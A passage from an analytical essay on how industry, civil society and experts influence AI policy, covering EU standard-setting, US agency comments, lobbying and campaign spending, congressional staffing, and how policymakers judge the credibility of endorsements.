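The standards were first due in April 2025. The Commission then moved the deadline to August 2026, when the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply, according to slides from the Council of the EU. When it became clear that the committee would miss this deadline too, the Commission proposed tying the start of those rules to when the standards were ready, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the rules will apply from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

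Companies that sell high-risk systems therefore gained at least 16 months, whether or not they caused the delay. People whom those systems assess for jobs or benefits have to wait longer for protection, as do small companies that can't afford their own lawyers and need to know what the law requires. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were stalling on purpose because they preferred international standards. That is possible, but there are more ordinary explanations. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, and nobody had ever written standards for fundamental rights. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their scope, structure and level of detail.

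The attempt to catch up gave some participants a clearer advantage. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC handed six late drafts to a small drafting group and decided to skip the formal vote on any standard that got a positive result in the public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would go into the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), so a union that spots a serious flaw at that stage may have to wait for a second edition to get it fixed. The drafters were drawn from experts who were already active, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. That is reasonable when time is short, but it favors people who already had the time to take part.

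The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a significant milestone. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force since October 14, but companies get the presumption of conformity only if the Official Journal cites it. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards* (2026), compiled by Luxembourg's government, lists the risk management standard, which has to address what is "acceptable", as still a draft. It counts 18 published JTC 21 documents of all kinds and 35 in development.

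### Capture or knowledge

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and her co-author Shaw make a regulatory capture argument, that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit their commercial interests and weaken protection for everyone else. In the university's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they propose that the Commission take charge of politically contentious subjects and issue "common specifications" instead. The Commission's explanation for companies' involvement is that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes people who build AI systems, most of whom work for companies, and that companies are also the main users of the standards.

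A committee without industry engineers would probably produce worse standards, because someone who has never built an AI system would struggle to write a useful test of its accuracy. But a company needs only one or two good engineers on the committee to share what it knows. Sending employees and consultants through several national delegations adds votes and apparent agreement without adding knowledge. Technical knowledge also doesn't explain what happened to the red lines in 2019, since an engineer at Nokia has no special expertise in whether governments should score their citizens.

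Industry has lost some important arguments, which is the strongest evidence that it has not captured the process outright. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, and it can refuse to cite any standard it considers too weak. This safeguard works best against a text that plainly contradicts the Act, and is less useful when the Act uses only the word "acceptable" and the committee picks a lenient but defensible meaning.

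Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, including limits on conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that these limits would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good objection to the conflict rules, but publishing each expert's employer and each consultant's clients would exclude nobody. On November 25, 2026, the European Ombudsman closed the inquiry that the group's complaint had prompted. The Ombudsman found no maladministration, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

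The Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs the system. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the technology policy group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on December 3, three small-business organizations supported the proposal's aims but asked for stronger representation. Their members are counted as industry in any tally of the committee, but few can afford to send an engineer.

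## Comments, lobbying and staff in Washington

People who want to shape federal AI policy write comments to agencies, hire lobbyists, pay for election campaigns or help supply the staff who advise legislators. Washington has no equivalent of JTC 21, where companies and their critics edit one text together. Commenting is open to anyone with an internet connection, but few can spend a million dollars on lobbyists. These four channels also leave different records, and public comments are the easiest to study but probably not the most influential.

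### Who brings evidence to agencies

A federal agency normally has to publish a draft rule, accept comments from anyone and consider them before it writes the final version. Agencies also issue requests for information before drafting a rule. Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies send regulators so much technical material that the companies gain control of the decision.

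Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in AI policy. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the public files in which an agency keeps a proposal or request and the replies to it. The dockets came from ten agencies, and each had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The researchers excluded form letters, supplementary attachments and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. Individuals had written about 80% of the short comments, so the study mainly describes organizations and people with time to write at length.

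A language model then picked out the sentences in each comment that cited a source and matched them to links, footnotes or reference lists. In a test on comments that people had labeled by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the type, and about a fifth of what it returned was wrong. The researchers sorted the sources by kind and compared six types of commenter, adjusting for the length of the comment. The middle column of this table follows from their statistical model:

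| Commenter | Sources in a comment of typical length | Compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | About eight times as many research articles |
| Civil society | 9.3 | At least twice as many sources of every kind |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | More than three times as many government documents |
| Trade associations | 6.7 | More than three times as many legal sources |
| Businesses | 4.0 | (They cite mostly websites) |
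| Individuals | 2.5 | Fewer sources of every kind |

The differences among the top four groups aren't statistically significant, but all four clearly cite more than businesses do. Companies therefore don't seem to be overwhelming agencies with studies, at least not through public comments. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cite much more law.

From these results, Tran and colleagues classify civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options in front of officials, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow it. That goes further than the data allow, because the researchers acknowledge that they didn't record which policies a comment favored. A campaign group could cite thirty papers that all support the same ban. A company might cite nothing but describe test results that nobody else has, which an agency could find more useful than a long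 bibliography.

Commenters of all types cited themselves. More than half did so at least once, and 38 organizations accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations.

The study can't show whether any of this affected regulators, because it measures only what commenters supplied, and many of the dockets haven't led to a regulation.

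### Being cited and changing the text

Research on other federal rules gives some idea of what officials do with comments. Alexander Love studied 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, as Tran and colleagues report. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to protect their rules in court while keeping control of the policy. Courts have long required agencies to respond to comments when they make rules, and the Supreme Court now treats this as a procedural obligation (Levin 2025, *Yale Law Journal Forum*). An organization that presents a citation in a final rule as evidence of influence may therefore be pointing to a comment the agency rejected.

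| What happened | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The group was present | Its comment is in the docket | Whether anyone considered it seriously |
| The agency cited it | The final rule's explanation mentions the comment | Whether the comment changed anyone's mind |
| The text changed | The draft and the final rule differ on that point | Whether the agency would have changed it anyway |

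The last unknown is the hardest to resolve. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) tried to narrow it by splitting environmental rules into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. They matched these to 70,075 comments and checked which obligations the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had revised. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others.

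A controversial rule may attract both more comments and more rewriting, which could explain this pattern even if the comments had no influence. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Obligations that drew opposition weren't clearly more likely to change than those that drew support, and most revisions affected obligations that no commenter in the sample had addressed.

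This last result may be partly an artifact of missing text. More than half of the comments to the EPA consisted only of an attached file, and the researchers recovered the text of just 1,634 attachments. Organizations often send their detailed arguments as attachments, so long legal briefs may discuss some of the obligations that seem to have attracted no comment.

An older study, *When Will They Listen?*, is more encouraging about comments. It found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often. None of these studies is specifically about AI, but they suggest that a commenter who wants a clearer definition of "AI system" has a better chance than one who wants a different policy.

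### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan and received 10,068 responses in five weeks. For the Harvard working paper *The People Have Spoken* (2025), Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka read 45 of the responses closely and used a language model to classify the full set. The model labeled each response with up to two of six worldviews. In a trial, a second model gave the same labels about 85% of the time.

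The respondents chose themselves, so their responses can't be the "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI" that the paper describes. The category sizes could also mislead, because "civil society" includes private individuals, JPMorgan Chase and the US Chamber of Commerce as well as civil rights groups. Of the 9,583 comments the researchers kept, 9,318 (97%) came from this category, 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 16 from large technology companies. The researchers discarded another 485 comments as off-topic or too vague, including "Please bring some data centers to Utah!", which might still have been useful to a senator from Utah.

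The worldviews overlap with those in the wider debate. "Public interest AI" roughly matches the present-harms critics, while "accelerationist" is broad enough to include ordinary boosters. Few in industry were safety advocates, and Anthropic was the most vocal of them. The sharpest division was over whether federal law should override state AI laws (preemption). OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firms wanted this because they feared having to follow fifty sets of rules, while civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments. Several hundred comments did not fit these categories well because they opposed the whole direction of AI development, often arguing that generative AI is built on stolen creative work.

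The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, it includes another attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Iyer (2025), in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, describes the plan's push to remove federal rules and build infrastructure faster. Partnership on AI, in *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, welcomes its support for shared computing, open-source AI and the evaluation of AI systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out in *AI in every home* that the three executive orders accompanying the plan bind federal agencies, while the plan does not.

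| Worldview | Example of a request | Closest match in the plan or the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Preempt state AI laws (OpenAI, Meta) | Another attempt to stop state AI rules |
| National security | Build more AI infrastructure (Amazon) | Faster permits for data centers |
| Open AI | Support open models (Meta, IBM) | Support for open-source AI |
| Responsible AI | Fund shared computing for research (Microsoft) | Support for shared computing |
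| Safety | Require tests for national security risks (Anthropic) | Support for evaluations |
| Public interest | Enforceable bias audits (the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition) | An order against "woke AI" in government, which points the other way |

Large companies clearly got more of what they asked for than civil rights groups did. A majority of the plan's 103 recommendations had seen some progress a year later, according to Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). But the match between the plan and the companies' comments doesn't show that the comments influenced it. President Trump had ordered the removal of barriers to American AI leadership in January, before the White House asked for comments, so a company that requested fewer rules in March was recommending what the administration had already decided to do.

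It would be a better sign of influence if the administration granted a request it otherwise had little reason to grant. The plan's support for evaluations may be an example. Anthropic had asked for more government testing, and the plan otherwise moved away from the Biden administration's focus on safety. But officials may have wanted evaluations for their own reasons.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* shows how hard it is to trace an idea. Its author had argued, in both a comment and a published paper, that government must adopt AI as quickly as the private sector does. The plan aims to speed up adoption, but officials could have got the idea from either document, from a conversation or from somebody else.

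### Consultations in three countries

Few people take part in most AI consultations, in the United States or elsewhere. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI in 2023. In 2024, the US received 326 on open-weight models and Colombia received 73 on a national roadmap. That is about 19 submissions per million people in Australia and roughly one per million in the US and Colombia.

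The mix of respondents also differed widely between countries. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments and 36% of the published Australian ones, while academics sent more than half of Colombia's. Part of the reason may be how the governments sought comments. Colombia gave people just over a week, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. American officials publicized their request mainly in the government's official journal and in speeches at Washington think tanks. Australia allowed two months and held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants.

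Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That fits Colombia, which published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and no indication of what had changed. It also seems fair to the American agency, which said it had listened but didn't show how comments affected its report. It is harsh on Australia, where officials published a response citing particular submissions and set up a temporary expert group after commenters had asked for specialized oversight. Those steps didn't change the law, but they went further than acknowledging the comments.

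### Whom state committees hear from

State governments also get advice from committees. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. They scored how thoroughly each report covered the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, such as health and education. The reports consistently gave more attention to benefits than to risks, and none mentioned a risk in agriculture.

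New Jersey's report recommends public engagement, but of the 35 outsiders who informed it, 19 came from industry, 11 from academia and only three from civic groups. By comparison, Miller counted about 41% of the early guests at the Senate's AI forums as industry.

The committees took some present harms seriously. Half of their 18 reports discussed AI that works less well for some groups of people, compared with 17% of the research documents the study used for comparison. None of the reports mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, even though this is safety advocates' central worry and the heads of several frontier AI companies had expressed it in public. Of the research documents, 48% covered this risk.

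Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the states, because the research documents set out to classify AI's risks. Eleven of the 18 states had given economic growth as a reason for studying AI, so their committees might have emphasized its benefits whomever they invited. The wishes of the governor or legislature may explain both whom the committees invited and what they emphasized.

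### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Federal law requires organizations to report what they spend on lobbying, so the totals are fairly easy to find. OpenAI and Anthropic were small players until recently. Together they spent about $6 million in 2025, compared with $26 million at Meta and $16.5 million at Google, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. In the first half of 2026 the two companies nearly matched their total for the whole of 2025. These are the half-year figures from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report on the filings:

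| Company | First half of 2026 | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, a record for the two companies, and Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, describes another spike in the third quarter. Meta still spent the most of any large technology company that quarter, $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

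The technology industry as a whole spends much more on lobbying than the frontier AI companies do. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence* (2026) counted $20 million in lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations between January and March, or about $220,000 a day. Not all of this was about AI, since companies like Meta also lobby on social media and privacy.

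The total of these sums doesn't measure the strength of one side, because the companies disagree on some policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, and Nvidia makes money by selling chips abroad, so some of the spending probably cancels out. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the White House quite different advice about mandatory testing and state laws.

The filings show how much effort companies put into lobbying, but not whether it works. It doesn't always work. In 2025 many companies wanted to be free of state AI laws, but Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on them. A lobbyist's biggest success may also leave no public record, for instance if a legislator drops a clause before anyone else sees the draft. A commenter's request, by contrast, stays in the docket, where a researcher can compare it with the final rule.

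### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 2026) estimated that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. That is about thirty times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025. The center, which wants to reduce the role of money in politics, compares the donors to the cryptocurrency industry, which used the same methods to resist strict regulation.

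The center's $180 million total combines money from donors who disagree about AI regulation. They include OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Anthropic. Brockman is a major funder of Leading the Future, which tries to discourage AI regulation, while Anthropic has asked the White House for mandatory tests. The total therefore indicates how much the industry as a whole cares about elections, but not how much boosters outspent safety advocates.

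The midterm elections in November went badly for parts of the industry despite its large budget. Voters opposed the industry in nearly all the local measures on data centers, and Hashim and Irwin wrote that Leading the Future stumbled while committees on the safety side gained ground.

The results are much weaker evidence about whether campaign money works. Committees choose which races to enter, so one that backs candidates who were already likely to win will win most of its races even if its advertisements persuade nobody. A committee that spends heavily on close races may gain votes for its candidates and still lose most of those races. The local measures were about data centers, not candidates or AI safety laws. Party also matters in a national election, and a candidate who favors AI safety laws may win or lose for reasons unrelated to AI.

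Campaign money can also influence policy without changing the result of an election. Campaign Legal Center argues that the prospect of a super PAC's spending can determine who can run, and whether a newly elected official supports a bill that donors oppose. A legislator who has watched a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising might weaken a bill without receiving a threat. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so no one can yet compare its members' votes on AI with the sources of their campaign money.

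### Congress's missing experts

Lobbyists can more easily persuade legislators who can't check what they hear. According to Transformer, Congress has to write complicated AI laws with very few technical staff. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told the publication that staffers come to him and say their boss "wants to do something on AI", with no other direction.

From 1972 until the 1990s, Congress had its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports for congressional committees under a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators. Republicans under Newt Gingrich abolished the office as part of a push for smaller government. A team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has done similar work since 2019 and has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute considers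 the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

Companies fill much of the gap with briefings. These can be useful, since many of the people who understand AI best work for the companies that build it and earn salaries Congress can't match. But staff need to know which answers to distrust. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which has plenty of people who can explain chips to a committee and a strong interest in the rules on selling them. An engineer might accurately describe how a chip works but leave out how a foreign military could use it, and a staffer who doesn't know enough to ask won't notice the omission.

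The cheapest remedy would be for Congress to hire more experts. The OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money, and Zach Graves, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. That is little more than half of the AI donors' election spending. Kosar says Congress hasn't hired more experts because voters tend to think it already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

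### Fellows and who pays for them

Outside organizations also supply and train government staff. TechCongress places technologists in legislators' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places technology experts in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff who already work in government, and helps run a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. A fellow may have more opportunity to affect a law than any commenter, because they can be in the office when a legislator decides what to put in a bill.

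Transformer reports that some critics of these fellowships think they too often have links to the technology industry, while others worry about donors close to the safety community. In 2023 Politico reported that the charity Open Philanthropy had funded Horizon fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Critics feared that these fellows would turn officials' attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination. They also feared that the resulting rules, such as licenses for powerful models, would protect the leading companies from competition.

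Horizon replied that the program doesn't pursue a particular policy agenda, and Open Philanthropy said it didn't take an active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Fellows also work for the legislator, who can ignore their advice. These points are a good answer to the charge that a donor dictates policy, but they don't fully address the concern about who gets in. A program that recruits through people who already think about advanced AI will attract applicants who take the technology's risks seriously, even if nobody asks about their views.

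Whether fellows have changed any laws is harder to establish. Offices that ask for an AI fellow are presumably already more interested in AI, so they would probably write more AI bills even without one. A fair test would compare offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one. This would show whether fellows affect legislation, but not whether their funders' views do.

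Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships are good on the whole, particularly if they persuade skilled people to stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Permanent staff would have opinions too, and some would come from AI companies or safety groups. But Congress would choose them and pay their salaries, and they could stay long enough to learn which briefings turned out to be wrong.

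## Why policymakers believe some agreed items and not others

Congress couldn't check every claim about AI that reaches a legislator's office, even if it hired many more experts. But an aide can find out who supports a consensus item, what those supporters might gain from it and whether the legislator could vote for it. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013), which describes an experiment with congressional staff in Washington, proposes that legislators and their aides judge whether a coalition is credible instead of examining what it claims.

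An agreed item can seem credible for at least five reasons, and each of them can mislead:

| Source of credibility | What an official may infer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The supporters understand the subject | They may know the technology but not the law |
| Apparent disinterest | They have no selfish reason to support it | The benefit to them may be hard to see |
| Breadth across opponents | Few people will attack it | It may be too vague to oppose |
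| Precision | Someone has worked out the details | Exact wording can still be wrong |
| Fit with the official's aims | Supporting it will pay off | A useful claim can be false |

### Expertise

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked US state legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. The survey ran in late 2021 and early 2022, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, about 2% of those contacted. Academics and think tanks ranked second on average in both parties for ethical and social questions, and third in both for security and economic competition. Private companies divided the parties most, with Republicans ranking them a standard deviation higher than Democrats. A professor's signature should therefore help an agreed item with either party, while a company's should help mainly with Republicans. But the survey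 put academics and think tanks in a single category, so it can't show whether legislators trust a university computer scientist more than a think tank with a known political leaning.

Two Colorado bills fit this pattern. In 2021, industry and civil rights groups testified on opposite sides of a bill about insurers' use of AI. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill that paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, and it won more Republican votes. The academics' support may not have been the reason, though. A representative of the state's police chiefs also wanted a pause, and the companies that sell facial recognition were poorly organized.

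Expert information doesn't necessarily get more attention than a good story. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six messages at random. Some offered expert information with a fact sheet, others told a story, and the control messages only introduced the think tank. The researchers also varied whether a message emphasized technological competition or ethics. Their 2024 account of the experiment, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, mentions a story about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

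They then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link, registered for a webinar on AI or attended one. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a gap too small to show that stories work better. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about competition in both parties. Offices engaged more if their state had not yet passed AI laws, or if their legislature had more staff and money.

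These are relative increases. If 5% of the control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would bring the figure to only 6.7%. Clicking on a link also shows interest rather than belief, since an aide could read about Williams's arrest and still advise the boss to vote against a bill. And because the experiment didn't vary whether opposing camps agreed with the message, it can't show how much consensus adds to the effect of expertise.

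Legislators also get expertise from one another. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center about an experiment in which roughly 75 legislators in a Southern state received briefings on real bills. Legislators took cues from their best-informed colleagues and changed position when those colleagues did. Someone promoting an agreed item might therefore achieve more by briefing the one member others ask about AI than by sending the same report to everyone.

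### What a statement against interest is worth

A statement against interest is an endorsement that appears to harm the endorser's own interests. It can be strong evidence that a measure is good, but the harm matters only if it makes people less willing to endorse bad measures than good ones.

Suppose an official thinks a proposed measure is as likely to be good as bad, and a trade group would sign 90% of good measures and 80% of bad ones. Out of 100 good and 100 bad measures, the group would sign 170, of which 90 are good, so its signature should raise the official's confidence that the measure is good from 50% to only 53%. A second group, which would sign 50% of good measures and 10% of bad ones, would sign 60, of which 50 are good, so its signature should raise that confidence from 50% to 83%.

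In general, the official should multiply the odds that a measure is good by

P(sign | good) / P(sign | bad)

which is 1.125 for the first group and 5 for the second. The same method shows what to conclude when a group reads a proposal and refuses to sign:

| Group | Signs good measures | Signs bad measures | Belief if it signs | Belief if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
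| Selective | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

When a group that signs nearly everything refuses to sign a statement, that changes policymakers' beliefs much more than its signature would. Checking who is missing from a list of signatories is therefore useful, as long as the missing people saw the text.

Suppose signing starts to hurt the easy-to-please group, perhaps because it annoys customers, and the group signs half as often as before. It then accepts 45% of good measures and 40% of bad ones. The group signs less often and looks braver for it, but if good and bad measures are equally common, the share of signed measures that are good is still 53% (45 out of 85).

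Officials rarely know these rates. They can look at a group's record, but groups publish the letters they signed and seldom mention the ones they turned down.

### Ten signatures from one employer

If two selective endorsers judge a measure independently, their signatures multiply the odds by 25, which raises the official's confidence in the measure from 50% to 96%. Ten such endorsers would multiply the odds by almost ten million. No official should be that confident, because real endorsers talk to one another, read the same reports and often make the same mistakes.

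In the extreme case, ten colleagues sign whenever their employer approves. The employer has made only one decision, so their ten signatures justify the same 83% confidence as one signature. Ten independent endorsers who are easy to please would justify only 76%, less than a single selective endorser would.

On most real lists, the signatories are partly independent of one another. Almost half of the original signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worked at Anthropic, but most of their colleagues didn't sign, so they were presumably not just following the company. An official should count them as more than one piece of evidence but fewer than 533.

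A shared funder creates the same problem, and it is harder to spot because the endorsers have different employers. Tran and colleagues report that some scholars argue AI companies gain influence by funding academic research and sponsoring academic events. If so, a professor and a company engineer may be less independent than their job titles suggest, though the money doesn't make either of them wrong. Tran and colleagues also cite a study of tobacco regulation in which opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or were not peer reviewed. An official could check comments on AI policy for the same pattern.

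### Companies that ask for rules

Regulation may hurt a company's competitors more than the company itself, so a company that asks for it is not necessarily speaking against its own interest, even if it appears to be. A reporting duty that costs $5 million a year hardly matters to a company with billions in revenue, but it could put a startup out of business. A company may also want a mild federal law to displace stricter state laws, or a voluntary standard in place of a binding one.

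In 2019 Idaho became the first state to regulate the software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The law opened the documents behind these tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. One of its strongest supporters was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail. Jacobson and colleagues describe how the coalition's director helped draft and amend the bill. Bail reformers wanted to replace cash bail with the software, which would have taken business from these companies.

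A legislator who knew only that a business group wanted more regulation could have badly misread this endorsement. The association of criminal defense lawyers, whose members might have used the documents in court, opposed the bill because it considered the bail system's bias against poor people a more serious problem. Secret software in a courtroom is worrying no matter who complains about it, so the law may still be a good one, but the coalition's support added little evidence of that. An official can test a company's sincerity by asking whether it would support a version of the law that would cost it more than it would cost its rivals.

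### Coalitions of unlike groups

Researchers have studied breadth more thoroughly than the other sources of credibility, though most of their work does not concern AI. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2017) analyzed 4,757 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014 on which interest groups had taken public positions. Lorenz gave each organization a code for its industry or cause, counted the different codes among a bill's supporters, and subtracted the number among its opponents. On this measure, ten oil companies count as one interest, while an oil company, a union and a church count as three.

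The probability that a committee would take up a bill was 9.3% higher when the diversity of its supporters was one standard deviation above average rather than one below, a difference of about 18 industries and causes. An equivalent increase in the net number of supporting organizations, about 44 more, went with a 10.8% decrease. This comparison holds diversity constant, so the extra organizations are more of the same kind, which makes the decrease less surprising. Campaign contributions from the interests behind a bill had no clear effect.

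These are correlations, and lobbyists may join bills that they already expect to advance. Lorenz adjusted for the total number of groups involved and the sponsor's party and committee seat, but that can't fully rule this out. A bill that gets a committee's attention is also still far from becoming law. And diversity didn't make up for having a sponsor in the minority party.

Federal agencies also seem to respond to diverse coalitions. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied comments co-signed by groups on nearly 350 rules from 2005 to 2015, using plagiarism-detection software to find phrases shared by a comment and the final rule. Coalitions that combined different kinds of organization, such as a business and a civil liberties group, had more of their language in the final rules. Coalitions that combined Democratic-leaning and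 Republican-leaning groups had no such advantage, perhaps because an agency doesn't need votes from both parties.

Matching text isn't proof of influence, since both documents could be quoting the proposed rule or using standard legal phrases. Dwidar, a political scientist, told the Niskanen Center that removing the quotations by hand from about 225 comments barely changed the scores. The sample also started from active interest groups, so it doesn't represent all rules equally. The evidence on money is less settled. The published study found that better-resourced coalitions had more influence, but Dwidar reported no such advantage in the earlier interview.

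Diversity can also make a coalition less likely to succeed. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, examined 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions were more likely to get what they wanted on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less likely to on issues that attracted little. Junk argues that it takes effort for dissimilar partners to work together, and that politicians reward this effort only when they fear a backlash against a policy without broad support.

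If this carries over to AI, an alliance of unions, churches and technology companies should help with a prominent bill on chatbots and children. Building one might be a waste of effort for an obscure technical standard, which a few specialists could agree on faster. But none of these studies included a coalition of boosters and safety advocates. Their disagreement about what AI will do to the world may be harder to set aside than the usual conflict between a business and a union.

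### Precise wording

Agencies have good reason to like precise requests. Dwidar told the Niskanen Center that comments often propose exact changes to a rule and that agencies often copy them word for word. Such a change might add only five words, such as a clause outlawing religious discrimination. In another survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

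Legislators have to agree with one another before they can pass a law, and they find vague proposals easier to support. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 96% of state legislators favored careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating than to wait. Only 45% would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, the second most popular specific law after one on privacy.

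Idaho's bill originally required proof that the courts' software was free from bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, and legislators argued over whether anyone could supply such proof. After the sponsor dropped the requirement and kept the transparency rules, the bill passed unanimously.

People who write joint texts could try to satisfy both audiences by attaching a draft clause to a general principle and listing the signatories of each separately. An official could then see how much less support the clause has than the principle.

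### What the official wants

Committee chairs have limited time and prefer to spend it on bills that can pass. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz argues that chairs treat a diverse coalition as an early sign that a bill will survive the later stages. Consistent with this, diversity mattered more under divided government, when a bill has to satisfy a wider range of people.

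Lorenz's examples are two Republican bills from 2017. The health care bill failed, and its opponents represented a much wider range of interests than its supporters. The tax bill passed, and although more organizations opposed it than supported it, the opponents were less diverse. Two bills can't prove much, but they illustrate the argument. If the argument is right, a chair may act on a consensus item because the agreement shows that it is safe to support, without believing that it is true.

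Surveys of congressional staff give some indication of which items will suit them, but not always a reliable one. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* describes a poll by CNCT Capitol Pulse in which 57% of aides wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules and 37% wanted only federal ones. Support for the mix was almost identical among Republicans and Democrats, even though President Trump was pushing for preemption at the time. HillFaith doesn't give the number of respondents, so the similarity between the parties could be due to chance. Legislators may also vote differently from how their aides answered.

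A much larger survey suggests that officials may not read the agreed texts. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff. In 2026, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier and about the same as the shares who said so of experts and web searches. An aide who asks a chatbot to summarize a long expert report may never see the footnote in which three members dissented. The companies that make chatbots also have a stake in many of the laws these aides work on.

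### Separate evidence for each party

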